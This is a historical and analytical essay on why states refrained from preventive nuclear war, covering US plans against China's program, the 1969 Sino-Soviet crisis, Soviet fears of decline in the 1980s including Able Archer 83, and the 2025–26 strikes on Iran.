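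Fear that a few Soviet weapons would survive a first strike best explains why the United States did not attack in 1961 and 1963. The Soviet force fell well short of the standard for a secure second strike, because its bombers sat on unprotected bases and its missiles were few and slow to launch. But in 1961 the best plan a sympathetic analyst could devise still risked millions of American deaths, and in 1963 Kennedy accepted that even a first strike would bring unacceptable damage to the United States. Under the cost threshold above, a chance of retaliation well below certainty was enough to deter an attack when retaliation could destroy New York and Chicago.

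The United States therefore refrained from attacking before the Soviet Union had a secure second strike, including four years when the Soviets had no bomb, so a secure second strike cannot be the only cause of American restraint. Some of the peace that scholars credit to mutual vulnerability after the mid-1960s might have held without it. The other reasons for restraint were partly particular to the country and the time. The United States had an economy about four times the size of its rival's, so it could rearm instead of fighting, and it had allies whom the Soviet army could reach within weeks. A declining state without such reserves, or with nothing within its rival's reach to seize, would have had less reason to hold back.

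## China from 1963 to 1969: threats against a new nuclear power

Two American presidents considered attacking China's nuclear program before China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Five years later, Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy the small arsenal China had since built. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 and a few vulnerable ones in 1969, so comparing the two episodes gives some idea of how much a small arsenal protects its owner.

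### The American plans of 1963 and 1964

Kennedy's reasons were preventive. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the Chinese would be America's major antagonists from the late 1960s onward. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs what his officials then did from declassified papers.

In April General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a tactical nuclear strike on one Chinese target. LeMay advised against open force. The immediate aim was to make China sign a nuclear test ban, and he saw no guarantee that China would honor a treaty it had signed under duress. He also thought China might retaliate and widen the war if the United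 States acted alone, but might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

Kennedy therefore turned to Moscow, and in July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, because those without such weapons shouted the loudest. Waltz later built a theory on much the same idea. Burr and Richelson add that Khrushchev could hardly risk being caught plotting with Americans against another communist state.

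Taiwan was more willing. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on the nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou, in northern China, and he did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes that December, but the plan required so many sorties that they suggested also studying a nuclear attack.

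Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, made the most careful case against attacking. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future, since American forces could strike China and China could not strike the United States. In April 1964 he compared an American air attack, a Taiwanese air attack, sabotage by agents inside China and a Taiwanese team dropped by parachute. He thought success would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But American planners might not know of every important site, and China would probably rebuild underground within four or five years. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and an unprovoked attack would lose the United States much support abroad.

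Johnson's worry about unknown sites was better founded than he realized. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium from a reactor that they believed was at Baotou. Instead, it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson thought was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January 1964, so even a perfect raid on Baotou that spring would have left a working source of bomb material intact.

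On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting China's nuclear test go ahead rather than launching an unprovoked attack alone, and he agreed the same day. They kept open the option of bombing the sites if war with China broke out for other reasons. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, rebuffed a last US approach and said Chinese weapons had no importance against either superpower. Johnson was running for election on a peace platform and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War, which made restraint easier. The test did not end discussion of an attack. Two and a half weeks later, McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that the nuclear sites would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam.

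Nuclear deterrence cannot explain this restraint, because China did not yet have nuclear weapons. The simplest explanation is that the attack did not seem worth making. Kennedy believed that waiting would be very harmful. Robert Johnson doubted this, and also doubted that an attack would do more than delay the Chinese bomb.

### The crisis of 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to fear Chinese power. It had increased its forces near the Chinese border from 14 divisions in 1965 to between 27 and 34, and added nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles. Gerson's account of the crisis, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), draws on memoirs, Chinese and Russian scholarship, and declassified American papers.

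The border fighting of 1969 began on 2 March, when about 300 Chinese soldiers who had hidden overnight on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Mao probably meant the ambush as a single, limited lesson. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August, and he wanted to show that China would resist similar treatment. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as the act of a hostile government that no longer feared them. On 15 March the two armies fought on the island again, probably at Soviet initiative, and Soviet guns fired about 10,000 artillery rounds.

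Soviet leaders never made a direct nuclear threat, but the hints started at once. A radio broadcast in Mandarin on 15 March described Soviet nuclear rockets and claimed that China had none. Chinese leaders were unimpressed. A Chinese operator refused to connect a telephone call from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and the government gave no substantive answer to two Soviet proposals for border talks until late May. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told Mao in April that the Soviets were putting on an empty show of strength.

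Soviet pressure grew over the summer. In June Soviet bombers moved east and practiced strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, the western region where China had nuclear facilities. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department and asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman said he could not predict the response exactly, but that his government would be concerned and would want to stay out. Soviet officials asked foreign communist parties similar questions.

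On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the Soviet soundings but left out the one in Washington. The Chinese leadership set up a group that same day to plan evacuations and the next day ordered the border provinces to mobilize. On 11 September Zhou met Kosygin at Beijing airport and warned him that China would treat a strike on its nuclear bases as war and would fight to the end. Kosygin said he did not want war but never specifically ruled out a nuclear strike.

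His omission worried Chinese leaders, and so did an article in a London newspaper on 16 September. Victor Louis, a Soviet citizen with ties to the KGB, wrote that Soviet nuclear weapons were already aimed at China's nuclear facilities. Mao and his defense minister, Lin Biao, came to believe that the coming border talks would be cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October the central leadership had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The talks opened that month without an attack.

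### What China could have fired back

The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers. The DF-2 used liquid fuel, had a range of a little over 1,000 kilometers, and carried a warhead roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. From northeastern China it could have reached Vladivostok or Khabarovsk, but not Moscow, which was more than 3,000 kilometers from the nearest Chinese territory. If "a handful" means five bombers, and each bomber and missile carried one weapon, China could have used at most about 14 nuclear weapons.

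If each of the 14 had an independent 1 per cent chance of surviving a Soviet first strike and then reaching a city, the probability that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance each, it would be about 51 per cent.

Treating each missile's survival as independent overstates China's chance of retaliating, because missiles that sit unfuelled at a few sites are likely to survive or be lost together. In the extreme case, the chance that any gets through is 1 or 5 per cent, no better than for a single missile. Hiding and scattering the weapons would then protect China much more than building additional ones, because its protection would rest mainly on Soviet doubt about whether the target list was complete. American analysts' mistake about Baotou shows that such doubt was reasonable, although Soviet technicians had helped to plan the early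 Chinese program and may have known its sites better.

In the earlier model, a 4 per cent chance of losing the equivalent of the whole stake was enough to deter a declining state that trusted its own deterrent. One small warhead on Khabarovsk would probably have been a smaller loss than that for the Soviet Union, so a 1 per cent chance of it might not have been enough, though a 13 per cent chance probably would have been. These figures cannot establish whether the risk was enough to deter the Soviet Union, because the actual chances are unknown and small changes in them reverse the answer.

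### Why the Soviet Union held back

There is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders feared Chinese nuclear retaliation. Gerson reports that most Soviet military specialists expected a first strike to destroy the Chinese arsenal. Mao had told an Australian communist in November 1968 that China was, in a sense, still a non-nuclear power. However, American intelligence judged that Soviet leaders could not be entirely confident of destroying every deliverable weapon, and State Department analysts agreed. These were outsiders' guesses about Soviet thinking, but they were sensible.

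China's army frightened Soviet officials more than its nuclear force did. Chinese leaders had little faith in that force, so they threatened to answer even a nuclear strike with a long guerrilla war. China had about 59 lightly armed divisions near the Soviet border regions, which contained Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and stretches of the Trans-Siberian Railroad. Some officials in Moscow proposed burying nuclear mines along the border, which makes sense only as a defense against mass invasion. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, objected that a massive attack would bring world war and that a few weapons would leave China able to fight on. Shevchenko's memoir is one man's account, but it is consistent with the proposal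 for mines.

The American response probably mattered least. Davydov got a cautious answer, and the Nixon administration chose public neutrality. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had threatened nuclear reprisals against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson found no support for this in the archives, where the closest evidence is a recommendation to raise the American alert level if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons on China. However, Kissinger worried that American reactions to the soundings could influence Soviet plans. Soviet leaders also could not know that Washington would stay neutral, and Helms's remarks had made a surprise attack harder.

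All three explanations hold only if Moscow had a real plan to abandon. The Hoover Institution says that Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear strike. Gerson found no evidence of that, though he thinks Moscow may have given more thought to a conventional air strike on China's nuclear sites. He treats the nuclear hints as a way of forcing China to negotiate. His reading is more convincing, because Moscow discussed an attack with communist parties in Australia and Finland, which a government preparing a surprise attack has little reason to do. Officials in Washington disagreed at the time. The National Security Archive (2001) notes in its collection of declassified papers that some speculated about a Soviet attack on the nuclear sites. Secretary of State William Rogers put the chance well below even.

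If the threat was mostly bluff, the crisis is weak evidence that a small arsenal deters. It is weaker still because similar arguments against a strike had been made before China had any bombs. In August 1969 State Department analysts doubted that the Soviets would attack, since they might miss some weapons, China might rebuild and a long war might follow. Robert Johnson had given similar reasons in 1964. The arsenal did make missing a target more dangerous, because a Soviet planner's oversight in 1969 could lead to the loss of a city, while an American planner's in 1964 would have meant a failed raid.

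China's arsenal did not prevent smaller attacks. Soviet troops shelled Chinese soldiers in March and ambushed them in August. Soviet nuclear superiority had not prevented the Chinese ambush either, and Gerson thinks China's own weapons played little part in the decision to carry it out.

### What the Soviet threats achieved

Gerson regards the crisis as a rare success for nuclear coercion, and the timing supports this view. In May China had made talks conditional on a Soviet admission that the old border treaties were unequal, a condition it knew Moscow would refuse. China began war preparations the day Helms spoke, and two weeks later Mao agreed to the airport meeting without the admission. The CIA also concluded that the threats had led China to negotiate.

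Other pressures also pushed China toward talks. Mao had told Zhou as early as 22 March to prepare for negotiations. The killings in Xinjiang on 13 August had already convinced him that a larger war was possible, and the funeral of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh in September gave Kosygin an occasion to propose a meeting. The effect of the nuclear threat is difficult to separate from that of the border fighting because Soviet leaders used both together.

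The threats also led China to put its rudimentary force on full alert, which Soviet leaders almost certainly did not intend. China's leaders were frightened and expected an attack, and Gerson thinks the alert raised the danger of accidental escalation. The Soviet gains were modest by comparison. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the reopened talks ended the nuclear crisis, but the two countries took more than another decade to settle the border.

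## The Soviet Union in the 1980s: a declining power that feared a first strike

By 1983 the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads that could reach the United States, but its leaders still worried that the Americans would find a way to disarm it. They believed that their country was falling behind, especially in electronics, and that the gap would eventually affect the nuclear balance. This is the closest any episode since 1945 has come to the case of a nuclear state that trails a rival in computing and expects to lose its deterrent as a result. The Soviet Union did not attack, but its reasons are harder to establish than those for American restraint in the 1950s because Moscow has kept many of the relevant papers closed.

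### The decline as Soviet leaders saw it

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who had argued against a massive strike on China in 1969, was chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov telling him in 1983 that small children in America played with computers, while the Soviet Defense Ministry did not have one in every office. Ogarkov thought his country could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution too.

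In a May 1984 newspaper interview, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that accurate conventional weapons, linked to new sensors and control systems, were coming close to nuclear weapons in their effect. He also said that the nuclear arsenals had become so large and varied that neither side could destroy the other's in a single strike. His main worry was therefore an arms race that the Soviet economy could not win. The leadership removed him that September, and Western observers generally attributed his removal to his demands for more military spending.

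*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarizes an American review that describes a Soviet computer model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power. The figure probably came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, so it rests largely on one man's account.

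Soviet leaders seem to have worried more about the future balance of power than the present one. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet documents, reports that when the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers met in late 1983, they dropped their usual formulas and talked about how the West was pulling ahead. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff in Washington, reached a similar view. *Editorial Note*, an appendix to the State Department's official history of the period, quotes his judgment of January 1984 that Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about a military confrontation soon, but were very nervous about a decisive shift in the balance of power five to ten years ahead. This second fear is the one that drives preventive war.

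In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB before he became Soviet leader in November 1982, told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. It wanted military superiority, he said, so that it could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war." This is close to Fearon's description of a declining state, which fears the peace it will have to accept more than it fears invasion.

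### The missiles and the shield

Soviet planners worried in particular about two new American missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, because both were accurate enough to threaten hardened missile silos and command posts. NATO also planned to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, along with slower cruise missiles elsewhere in Western Europe. A Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes, and Soviet officials claimed it could hit Moscow. Yurii Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, compared the new weapons to a cocked pistol at the capital's temple.

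In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a partly space-based shield against ballistic missiles. Warsaw Pact analysts then described how the Soviet Union could lose its ability to launch a second strike. Accurate American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet force, and the shield would stop the surviving Soviet missiles when they were launched.

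A first strike combined with a missile shield was more dangerous than either alone. Suppose the Soviet Union had 8,000 long-range warheads. A shield that stopped 90 per cent of them would let 800 through, and a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent would leave 400. An attacker with both would face 40, which could still destroy the largest American cities. Even if the strike and the shield were each 99 per cent effective, 80 warheads would survive the strike. If each of those had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing the shield, there would be about a 55 per cent chance that at least one got through.

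The United States was not close to having such a shield, and Reagan wrote in his diary on the day he announced the plan that it might take 20 years or more. A partial shield could still have mattered in the way Andropov feared, if it made American leaders confident enough to press harder in a dispute.

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) traces the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to Soviet missile modernization in the 1970s, which had made Americans feel open to attack. Podvig argues that this vulnerability was not real. Soviet modernization therefore helped prompt the American weapons that contributed to Soviet leaders' fear.

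### How secure the Soviet second strike was

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States developed substantial ways of tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War, and that these succeeded to a degree few scholars have appreciated. Their argument disputes the assumption of most analysts at the time that an attacker could not find missiles on submarines or trucks, so any large power could easily acquire a secure second strike. *Article Review 41* (Ross 2015) lists the tracking methods that Long and Green describe. The US Navy listened for submarines with a network of fixed underwater sensors and with sensor arrays towed by ships. American agencies also intercepted radio signals, and later used satellites and drones to map and follow missiles on land.

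Ross finds the research careful and well documented, but he expects defenders of the older view to object that the argument often depends on words such as "likely" and "could have." Long and Green show that American intelligence was much better than experts believed, and they warn against reading a stronger claim into their article. A disarming strike is harder than gathering good intelligence because it must find and destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at about the same time. Suppose ten Soviet missile submarines were on patrol and the US Navy had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each one before it could fire. If those chances were independent, the chance of sinking all ten would be about 35 per cent. Each of the newer boats carried 16 or 20 missiles, most with several warheads.

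Soviet commanders had some idea that the Americans could follow their submarines. Historians usually attribute this partly to John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. The Soviet navy built quieter boats and kept many of its missile submarines in waters near home, where its own ships and aircraft could protect them. The army began to deploy long-range missiles on trucks in 1985. A state that learns of such a weakness can usually respond, and the Soviet Union did so even while its economy was slowing.

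Green then asked whether leaders believed in the nuclear revolution at all. His book *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) covers the competition of the 1970s. In *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Talmadge, Cunningham and Glaser (2021) debate his delicate nuclear balance theory, which holds that leaders do not treat mutual vulnerability as permanent, because new technology might end it and they cannot be sure that the other side regards it as permanent. They therefore keep competing for advantages that Waltz and Jervis thought pointless. Green argues that American officials used arms control to limit the number of weapons and so moved the competition toward quality, where the United States was stronger.

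Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, replies that Green has attacked a straw man. Jervis's own writing supports this objection, since he complained for years that American strategy ignored what nuclear weapons had changed. Evidence that officials acted otherwise does not necessarily refute a theory of what they should do. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, credits Green with questioning how well Cold War theory matched practice. In the same discussion, the political scientist Scott Sagan stresses organizational and bureaucratic causes. If military services wanted new missiles for their own reasons, an arms race is poor evidence that national leaders feared losing their second-strike capability.

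Green gives strong evidence about arms racing but less about war. A government can spend heavily on nuclear advantage and still regard any nuclear war as a disaster. His argument is relevant to preventive war only if leaders came to think that one side could gain a large enough advantage to fight a nuclear war without being ruined.

### RYaN and Perimeter

Many senior Soviet officers had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and the leadership's first response was to look for signs of another. RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack," began in 1981 as a KGB plan to collect warning signs. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of indicators to watch for, including unusually full parking lots at government buildings, large blood drives, the removal of museum collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

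The KGB's larger aim was to have computers weigh all this information faster than analysts could. Miles describes RYaN as a research project for most of its life, which the KGB ran from a research institute rather than an operational department. The intelligence services were still arguing about the indicators in late 1983 and settled on a final list of 292 only in 1986. Some Soviet-bloc officials also distrusted the technology. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time."

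Miles's account is hard to reconcile with the story that a computer was already producing alarming figures by 1984. But the KGB could have had a crude index of national power without a system that detects an attack, because the index is much easier to build. Gordievsky said that KGB posts had to send alarming information even when the officers there did not believe it, so the reports going into the system could have reflected headquarters' own fears, which it then took as evidence.

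The Soviet Union also had to make sure it could retaliate after an attack on its leaders. Its satellites could give at most 25 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States, and a Pershing II would arrive sooner. Such short warning gave the leadership a reason to fire early. A CIA study published by the National Security Archive (2025) found a strong bias in Soviet doctrine toward preemption on a massive scale. According to the study, the Pershing II added to the incentive to strike first once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent.

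Perimeter, a system the Soviet military put into service in 1985, reduced that incentive. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and send launch orders to the remaining missiles. A strike on Moscow would therefore no longer prevent retaliation, and leaders who received an uncertain warning could wait. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter the Americans. But it could still calm Soviet leaders, whose fear was the most likely cause of a preemptive attack.

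### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practiced the release of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, later described the unusual Soviet reaction in a memorandum. Fighter-bomber units in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every unit, it covered at least 108 aircraft. An American intelligence report from that December described an alert in the Soviet air army in Poland that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots knew only part of this at the time, and he advised against raising the American alert level in response.

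His memorandum prompted a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers to the White House. Its report of February 1990 drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The Board had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. It criticized 1984 intelligence estimates that treated the war scare as propaganda. It thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger."

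Miles rejects this reading and argues that the story of a near-war comes almost entirely from Gordievsky, whose account later writers repeated, citing one another. East German military papers show that Warsaw Pact officers knew the exercise's script in advance and understood that it was practice. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings, on 15 and 24 November, dealt mainly with domestic business. Officials who should have known of a crisis, including Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, later denied that there had been one. Miles also points to 26 September, when a Soviet warning satellite reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer dismissed the alarm and the General Staff agreed at once, which suggests that they did not expect an attack.

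The two sides mostly rely on different kinds of evidence. The Board had intelligence about what air units did, and Miles has papers and interviews about what leaders thought. Both could be largely right if air force commanders took precautions against an attack that the Politburo did not expect. They still conflict directly on the dates. Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, and he reasonably asks why frightened commanders would relax then. But the Board reported that ordinary Soviet flights were suspended until 10 November. If the alert also lasted until then, this part of his case is weaker.

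The Politburo's silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Andropov was seriously ill and making what decisions he could from his sickbed. Miles counters that Andropov's guards remembered no emergency visits, and that the Politburo had met without him in September, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. The written record may not improve soon, because the State Department has deleted the appendix containing Perroots's memorandum from its official history, according to the National Security Archive.

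Even on the Board's account, the danger in 1983 was a preemptive Soviet attack. Soviet forces were preparing for an attack they thought might be coming, and nobody has produced evidence that they planned to start a war because of the military balance expected in 1990. Decline could still have raised the risk of sudden war without anyone deciding on a preventive one, because officials who already believed that the United States was seeking a first-strike capability had more reason to misread an exercise.

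### Countermeasures and arms control

Soviet scientists soon concluded that they did not need to match the American shield. The Soviet Union could add warheads and decoys, shorten the time that American sensors could see its missiles' engines burning, or attack the satellites the shield would depend on. Each of these looked far cheaper than the defence itself. In 1985 Paul Nitze, who had led the team behind *NSC 68* and now advised Reagan on arms control, said that a defence would be worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than overcoming it. SDI never came close to meeting that test.

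After becoming leader in March 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev still spent two years trying to stop SDI through negotiation. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan discussed eliminating most or all of their long-range missiles, but the talks failed over Gorbachev's demand that SDI stay in the laboratory. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, argued publicly that SDI would not work and should not hold up arms reductions. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for an agreement on missiles in Europe. The treaty that followed in December removed the Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles under it as the United States did.

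The 1991 agreement on long-range weapons did not restore the balance that Soviet leaders had feared losing. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance against Moscow. Both governments claimed to want stability but disagreed about what it required, and the treaty followed the American version. The Soviet Union thus accepted, without fighting, the worsening terms that the standard theory expects a declining state to dread as its rival grows stronger.

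### Why no preventive war came

Soviet officials had long doubted that they could win a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Defense Ministry study that found Moscow would not win even if it struck first. By the 1980s, submarines carried roughly half of U.S. long-range warheads, and a Soviet first strike could not realistically have destroyed them all.

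In the earlier model, a declining state that loses faith in its own deterrent is harder to keep at peace, so fear that the United States could disarm the Soviet Union with a first strike strengthened the Soviet motive for war. But even a state with no faith in its deterrent would hold back if it saw a 4 per cent chance of retaliation ten times as bad as losing the whole stake, and Soviet planners had no grounds for putting the chance anywhere near that low. Deterrence could therefore have held even if Soviet leaders believed their gloomiest forecasts, though this does not prove that anyone in Moscow considered an attack and rejected it for this reason.

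Gorbachev's aims cannot explain Soviet restraint in the years before he took office, when tension was highest, but they explain much more of what came after. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, although Soviet troops were stationed in several of the countries. His predecessors had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Waltz had argued that a nuclear state does not need buffer territory, so a secure deterrent may have made the loss easier to accept. But the Soviet Union already had a large nuclear arsenal when it invaded Czechoslovakia, so the change of leader probably mattered more.

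Economic limits are a less convincing reason for Soviet restraint. A slowing economy makes a long war harder, but it is also a reason to fight before the economy weakens further, and a nuclear attack would have used existing weapons. According to the Board's report, the Soviet Union also raised military procurement by 5 to 10 per cent in 1983, at the expense of civilian goods, and converted tractor plants to make tanks. If so, it still had some capacity to prepare for war.

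The possibility that Soviet leaders misjudged their decline is harder to dismiss. Gorbachev came to power expecting reform to revive the economy, and a leader who expects to recover has good reason to wait, as Nitze's team did in 1950. Ogarkov was more pessimistic about reform, but even he thought a disarming strike was impossible. If most Soviet leaders believed the decline was reversible, or that their missiles would remain safe whatever happened to the economy, the usual motive for preventive war was weaker than it looks in hindsight.

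Certain documents could help distinguish between these explanations. General Staff studies from 1981 to 1985 on the results of a Soviet first strike would support the deterrence explanation if they showed that leaders decided against attacking because they expected American retaliation. Economic forecasts from the same years would support the misjudgment explanation if they predicted recovery. If Andropov and Gorbachev received equally bleak forecasts but drew different conclusions, the leader's aims would explain more of the outcome. Advice against war because the country could not supply one would be evidence for economic limits.

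In the 1950s, an American study group proposed provoking a war, and a president wondered whether he had a duty to start one. Nobody has found evidence of similar Soviet thinking in the 1980s. Deterrence may have been so complete that the question never came up, but the record would look the same if Soviet leaders had not wanted a war.

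## Iran, North Korea and Russia: which attacks nuclear weapons have stopped

The Cold War cases ended without an attack on a nuclear program or arsenal, so they show only indirectly what nuclear weapons prevented. More recently, Israel and the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, in 2025 and again in 2026. The United States considered striking North Korea in 1994 and 2017 but did not, although in 1994 North Korea had at most one or two bombs. Ukraine has attacked Russia and India has attacked Pakistan, and neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with its nuclear weapons.

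### The attacks on Iran

Israel bombed Iran from 13 June 2025 until a ceasefire on 24 June. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Fordow lies inside a mountain, so American aircraft hit it with 30,000-pound bombs that burrow before exploding. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear programs, confirmed hits at all three sites but could not determine the damage inside Fordow (*Update on Developments in Iran (5)*, 2025). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told his board soon afterwards that he expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges there (UN News, 2025).

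Nobody outside Iran knew what had happened to its enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of this uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock could yield about ten. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors in July 2025. By September 2026 they had not seen the stock for more than a year, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

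The second attack began on 28 February 2026, two days after a third round of talks. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists four military aims that Trump announced that day: preventing an Iranian bomb, destroying Iran's missiles, weakening its allied militias and annihilating its navy. He also called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave a list of goals that did not include regime change, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026).

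The evidence fits a preventive motive better than a preemptive one, although Israel's defense minister called the attack preemptive. Trump described a future danger when he asked Americans to imagine how emboldened Iran would be once it had nuclear weapons. There was little evidence of an imminent threat. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had claimed that Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material, but The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* reports that independent experts rejected the claim. CSIS found that Iran had made no significant effort to restore its main nuclear sites since the previous June.

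The talks failed partly because of a commitment problem. Iran offered to dilute its uranium at home, while the United States wanted all of it sent abroad and an end to enrichment. A state that keeps its centrifuges and scientists can enrich diluted uranium again, and inspectors had no access to the sites they would have needed to check. The commitment problem cannot be the whole explanation, though. Oman, the mediator, said that Iran had agreed on 26 February never to stockpile enriched uranium, and that technical teams would meet the following Monday. Washington also wanted concessions on missiles and militias, which Iran refused to discuss.

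The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) claimed that American forces had met their objectives in 38 days. *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026), in the Long War Journal of FDD, an institute that favors a hard line on Iran, judged that the United States had degraded Iran's core military capabilities but had not fully achieved some of its stated aims. The government in Tehran survived, with Khamenei's son as supreme leader.

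In November Hegseth said that more than 80 per cent of Iran's nuclear industry had been destroyed, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Inspectors still did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it held any uranium. Fighting had resumed in July over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. By early December it was the most intense since the summer, The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly* reported, and Trump was saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense."

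These results resemble what Robert Johnson warned of in 1964, that planners of a raid on China might miss important sites and that the program might continue underground. Iran may still fail to build a bomb, but the attackers cannot confirm that they have prevented it from building one.

The prospect of conventional retaliation did not protect Iran either. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. It also struck targets in Gulf states, reportedly including commercial data centers. The Pentagon put its own costs at $48.3 billion by November. Washington may have expected a much weaker response, because in June 2025 Iran had answered the American strikes with a single, well-signaled salvo at an air base in Qatar.

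### The strikes on North Korea that did not happen

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs, and American intelligence thought the country might already have one or two. William Perry, the US defense secretary, had the Pentagon prepare a strike with cruise missiles and aircraft. He and Ashton Carter, then one of his deputies, later wrote that they were highly confident the strike would destroy the site without spreading radioactivity, but thought a war would probably follow.

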